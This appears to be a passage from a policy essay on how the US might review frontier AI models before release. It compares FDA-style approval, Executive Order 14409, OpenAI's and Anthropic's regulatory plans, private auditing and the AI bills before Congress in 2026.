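*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA's oversight of AI medical devices as the most accountable of the systems it examined, largely because the agency can order changes and withdraw products. But most of those devices do one narrow task, and the paper found that the FDA had not authorised any that used generative AI. If the agency struggles to assess a chatbot for a single medical purpose, a new regulator would find it harder to assess a general-purpose model.

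Speed would also be a problem. A ten-month review starting when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 would have lasted until April 2027, long after it released GPT-6 Astra. Supporters of such reviews might answer that they are partly meant to slow companies down. An AI review could also be much shorter than a drug review, since testers don't have to wait months to see whether patients recover. But the delay would protect customers less if they could use a similar foreign or open model in the meantime.

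The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues on political grounds against an FDA for AI, which it says would probably punish companies the government dislikes. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval law would be constitutional and could give agencies room to adapt the rules. The Cato Institute's concern is that officials could misuse this flexibility.

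The FDA's history gives both sides some support. Its national priority vouchers seemed to reward companies that pleased the president, and it has had no permanent commissioner since May 2026. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect it to go without one for the rest of Trump's term. But a drug company that the FDA turns down at least gets written reasons and a known way to appeal.

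Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval for AI altogether, but they suggest learning from other kinds of regulation and improving the tests first. That seems sensible, since a regulator without a good test would have to either approve models it didn't understand or refuse them on suspicion.

### Thirty days for a drug and 30 days for a model

Both the FDA's rule on first human trials and Executive Order 14409 give the government 30 days, but the periods work very differently.

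| | First human trial of a drug | Covered AI model under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company take part? | Yes | No |
| What do officials examine? | Earlier results and a plan for the trial | A model close to release |
| What can they do if they find a danger? | Order a hold | Advise the company, or use another law |
| What if they do nothing? | The trial can start | The company can release the model to its chosen partners |
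| Must they explain an objection? | Yes | No |

In both cases, the company can go ahead if officials say nothing. But officials have the power to stop a drug trial, so their silence means they chose not to. They have no such power under the AI order, so customers can't tell from the silence whether officials were satisfied, ran out of time or objected privately.

The FDA can also let a trial start if it hasn't objected within 30 days, because it will have other chances to act. The first trial may involve only a few dozen people, and the company must report serious side effects and get approval before selling the drug. Until 1962, a new drug could also go on sale if the FDA failed to object in time. Congress then changed the law to require the agency's approval.

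An AI company that runs a limited preview also starts with a small group, but the order doesn't require the company to report what happens or return to the government before general release.

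## Where should the limits be drawn?

Few American proposals would let officials choose which models a company builds. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for public ownership is an exception. Most proposals concern models that are finished or nearly finished, and they differ on whether companies must submit them for testing and whether anyone can stop a release after a bad result.

### Should testing stay voluntary?

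The White House wants companies to cooperate by choice. President Donald Trump made the political case for this approach in a September 2026 social media post, linked in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" and that China would not hold back its own industry.

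Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a more careful case for waiting in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, though he no longer accepts it. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form AI's dangers would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic asked only for transparency. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of what the Mythos models can do to computer security.

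Competition is the main problem with relying on companies' goodwill. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a post by an individual on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies' safety promises weaken when rivals don't keep similar ones. A developer that delays a model to test it further may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer to wait.

The administration has also tried to limit what the states can require. According to the Hoover Institution, the administration issued an order against state AI regulation in December 2025 and urged Congress in March 2026 to set a uniform national standard. If Congress overrode the states without adding duties of its own, developers would face few binding safety rules in the United States.

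Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, doubts that the present system is voluntary. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay from late June 2026, he called it a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. That was too pessimistic, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, before officials had finished their framework. But his complaint about unknown requirements still applies, because the framework remains secret.

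Ball also described the drawbacks of delay. Developers earn back much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up, and they are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell worldwide. Engineers also need many real users before they can learn which safeguards work.

Groups as politically different as the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute share Ball's worry about licensing without a law. A trade group representing leading AI companies also told Politico it wanted a formal process instead of one-off licences, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Industry representatives said they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls.

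### Plans for binding rules

OpenAI published its plan in early June. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reproduces it with a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the plan, Congress would turn the common core of laws in California, New York and Illinois into federal law, then override state laws on the same risks. Congress would also make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, permanent. Once CAISI had enough skilled staff, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release.

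CAISI could recommend changes under this plan but couldn't block a release. The company would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

This would give the public much more evidence without letting one government office decide what people may use. Khan accepts that advantage but sees a serious weakness when the danger is catastrophic, because publishing a warning doesn't stop the release and a later lawsuit can't undo the harm. The deadline also means the test would be weakest when CAISI has the most work. And if Congress overrode state laws before CAISI had working methods, the old rules would be gone before the new ones could function.

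OpenAI would benefit from its own plan, because one national law is easier to follow than several state laws and the tester couldn't hold up its launches. The plan may still be right, but OpenAI's interest in it is a reason to look closely at the deadline and the tester's lack of a veto.

Anthropic wants someone to have a veto. In its June 30 statement on Fable 5, it asked for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". It had published the details of its plan on June 10, two days before the Commerce Department cut off its models, so the plan wasn't a reaction to that order.

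The plan in Anthropic (2026) covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that makes the other three worse. An independent evaluator would then publish a review of each company's risk report.

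A government agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. But it could act only on listed grounds, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the company or the evaluator that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It couldn't act on its own assessment of the danger. That would protect companies from a hostile official, but it would also stop the agency from acting on a threat that its experts knew of and the evaluator had missed.

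When Anthropic published the plan, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company was trying to lock in its own dominance. The size thresholds partly address this concern, because they would exempt a start-up with $20 million in sales and a $50 million research budget. But they would also miss a small company that learned to train a dangerous model cheaply, so Anthropic suggests later adding a threshold based on abilities. Amodei wrote that the company intended to back its legislative proposal with substantial funding, so this is also a lobbying campaign.

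Ball proposes that private auditors check the whole company instead of testing each model. The government would certify the auditors, who would examine whether a company followed its own safety plan and how it used AI to build better AI. Congress could make certification compulsory, or reward it with government contracts or some protection from lawsuits. Ball (2025) had argued for regulating large developers in a paper he co-wrote before joining the White House. One reason to regulate developers rather than individual models is that a company can cause harm with a model it uses only internally. Another is that future models may change every day, which would make it hard to say which version the government had approved.

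Ball disclosed that he was about to work for OpenAI and was affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of auditing. He also acknowledged the plan's main weakness, which is that a company would initially write the rules its auditors checked. He answered that nobody yet knows how to write excellent safety rules, and that the leading companies are best placed to start.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set requirements for frontier models and let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily. Any restriction would require disclosure and be open to challenge in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. These checks would apply whichever law officials used, so they would also cover export orders like the one against Fable 5.

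| Plan | Who examines the model or company | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| White House order | Government testers, if the company agrees | Nobody under the order; officials keep their older powers |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, plus certified private assessors | Nobody |
| Anthropic's framework | The company and an independent evaluator | An agency, perhaps only through a court |
| Ball's certified auditors | Private auditors approved by the government | The government, if it made certification compulsory |
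| Center for American Progress | Left for Congress to decide | The executive branch, temporarily |

### How much say should the public have?

The argument for more public control starts from the fact that much of the harm an AI model causes can fall on people outside the company that released it. Suppose releasing a model a month early would earn a company $300 million but add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a cyberattack that costs the country $500 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, so the country would be better off if the company waited. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost is $50 million, and it would still expect to profit from releasing early. Competition adds to the incentive, because a company that waits might also lose customers.

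OpenAI and Anthropic both accept some version of this argument. OpenAI's blueprint states that no single lab or company should decide how fast AI develops. Khan adds that lawmakers would need their own expertise to make this democratic, because approving a plan a company wrote for them isn't the same as choosing one.

Giving officials this power is risky because they could favour companies that support the president. The Cato Institute thinks the danger of retaliation is particularly high for a product that can create speech. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly demanding changes to a model's political answers before they allow its release, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

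Compulsory tests could also protect the largest companies from competition. Khan compares them to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes able to compete at the frontier. Delaying a release hurts defenders as well as attackers, although a limited preview reduces the harm to defenders who are given access.

Most of these problems come from officials having too much discretion, which they would keep without a new law. The government can already use export controls and contracts against a developer it dislikes. People who worry about favouritism therefore have a reason to want a law, as long as it also limits those powers. A law that only added a fair review would leave officials free to send another letter like the one Anthropic received.

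### Six ways to limit the power

With **published criteria**, a company would know before setting a launch date what it has to show, and favouritism would be easier to detect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 because the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. For example, any company that runs a power grid and passes a security inspection might qualify.

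Written criteria leave officials less flexibility. Ball thought a safety standard written in June might be irrelevant by September, and officials might face a danger their criteria didn't mention. Officials should keep the test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass, or to score just below the threshold. They could still publish which abilities they test and what a company has to do after a bad result.

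**A fixed deadline with release by default** would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely by never finishing their review. But if four companies submitted models in the same week and CAISI had enough staff to test only two, the other two might be released untested. The studies of rushed approvals suggest that drug regulators have also had trouble with deadlines.

Khan suggests a limited extension in place of automatic release. Another option, from one version of Anthropic's framework, is to let the government impose an emergency restriction that ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. This seems better suited to rare, severe dangers, because it lets officials act quickly but makes them prove their case soon afterwards. Neither kind of time limit requires much secrecy, and officials could publish the start and end dates of most reviews.

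**Written reasons** would help a company fix the right problem and let outsiders compare cases such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Writing them takes staff time, and a full explanation could show attackers how to exploit an unrepaired flaw. The company would need the full version, while the public could get a summary at first and more detail after the repair.

Any exception that allows information to be kept secret can grow. Anthropic would let companies make only necessary redactions to their own reports and have the evaluator review them. Khan warns that the categories for redaction in OpenAI's plan, which include trade secrets and security, could cover almost anything. Khan wants a regulator to hold the complete version and someone to settle disputes. Officials could hide a weak argument by classifying it, so their explanations would need a similar check.

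**An appeal** would give a company a remedy when officials make a mistake or act out of spite. Anthropic proposes fast court review, and one of its options would require the agency to sue before imposing any penalty. That is the strongest protection in any of these plans, but it could leave a dangerous model on sale during the lawsuit. Judges would also have to hear classified evidence in private and decide technical questions they rarely face.

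A right to appeal helps only companies that are willing to use it, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI went to court over the restrictions of summer 2026. Giving customers or independent groups the right to challenge a restriction would help, but it would also lead to more lawsuits.

**Separating the testers** from political staff and from agencies that buy AI would make it harder for either to influence test results. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which work mainly for the government and don't depend on AI developers for money. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, although adding more would take time and money. But they would be much less independent of the government than of developers, because the Pentagon would choose them, and it is both a major AI customer and Anthropic's opponent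 in court.

Private auditors have an incentive to be lenient if the companies they examine pay them. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them at random in important cases, so that a developer can't choose a lenient one. Ball prefers private bodies partly because they can pay staff far more than the government can. Khan replies that there are only about five leading developers, so the government could test them itself, probably sooner than it could build an audit industry. It would have to recruit from those developers, so it would also need rules on conflicts of interest and on when staff could return to them.

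An elected government still has to answer for a decision to stop a release. The testers could publish their conclusions, leaving out dangerous details, before a named official decides what to do. The official could overrule the testers, but the public would be able to see that this had happened.

**A bar on using test access for other purposes** addresses a risk that grows as tests improve. An intelligence agency might want to use a model without safeguards to break into foreign networks, and a purchasing office might use what the testers learned in contract negotiations. Companies that feared this would probably share less.

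Anthropic's framework would forbid evaluators to copy, keep or disclose confidential information, and would require strong security from anyone with privileged access. A similar rule for government agencies would need an exception for repairs, since testers who find a flaw in a hospital system should be able to warn the hospital. The rule might also deprive the government of a useful intelligence tool for a few weeks. It would be hardest to enforce on classified computers, where the records of use would have to stay secret. An inspector with a security clearance could check those records and report publicly whether agencies had followed the rule.

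### What is before Congress?

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main frontier AI bills. The most ambitious was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released for comment on June 4, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). It would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Khan estimates that it implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget.

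In exchange, the draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

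On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill taken from the draft, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require risk plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with duties that vary by developer size (sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Officials would learn much more about a company's models, but the duties wouldn't by themselves stop a launch. The sponsors also want uniform national standards, so the argument over state laws is likely to continue.

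Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Solender reported that they wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House wouldn't act before the November elections.

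Democrats won both houses in those elections and take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, had already privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if his party won the House, according to Solender.

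Even if no bill passes, a committee could use hearings to demand the secret framework, ask Commerce officials why they recalled Fable 5, and question the companies about what they changed.

Passing a law will be harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the news site Transformer in November 2026, said strong legislation was much more likely than before but would still need his signature.

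CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest laws close to what companies already did had passed. Requirements for audits and incident reports therefore look more likely to pass than a power to block releases. Limits on how officials use their existing powers may be the hardest to enact, because either Trump would have to accept restrictions on his own administration or two-thirds of both houses of Congress would have to override his veto.
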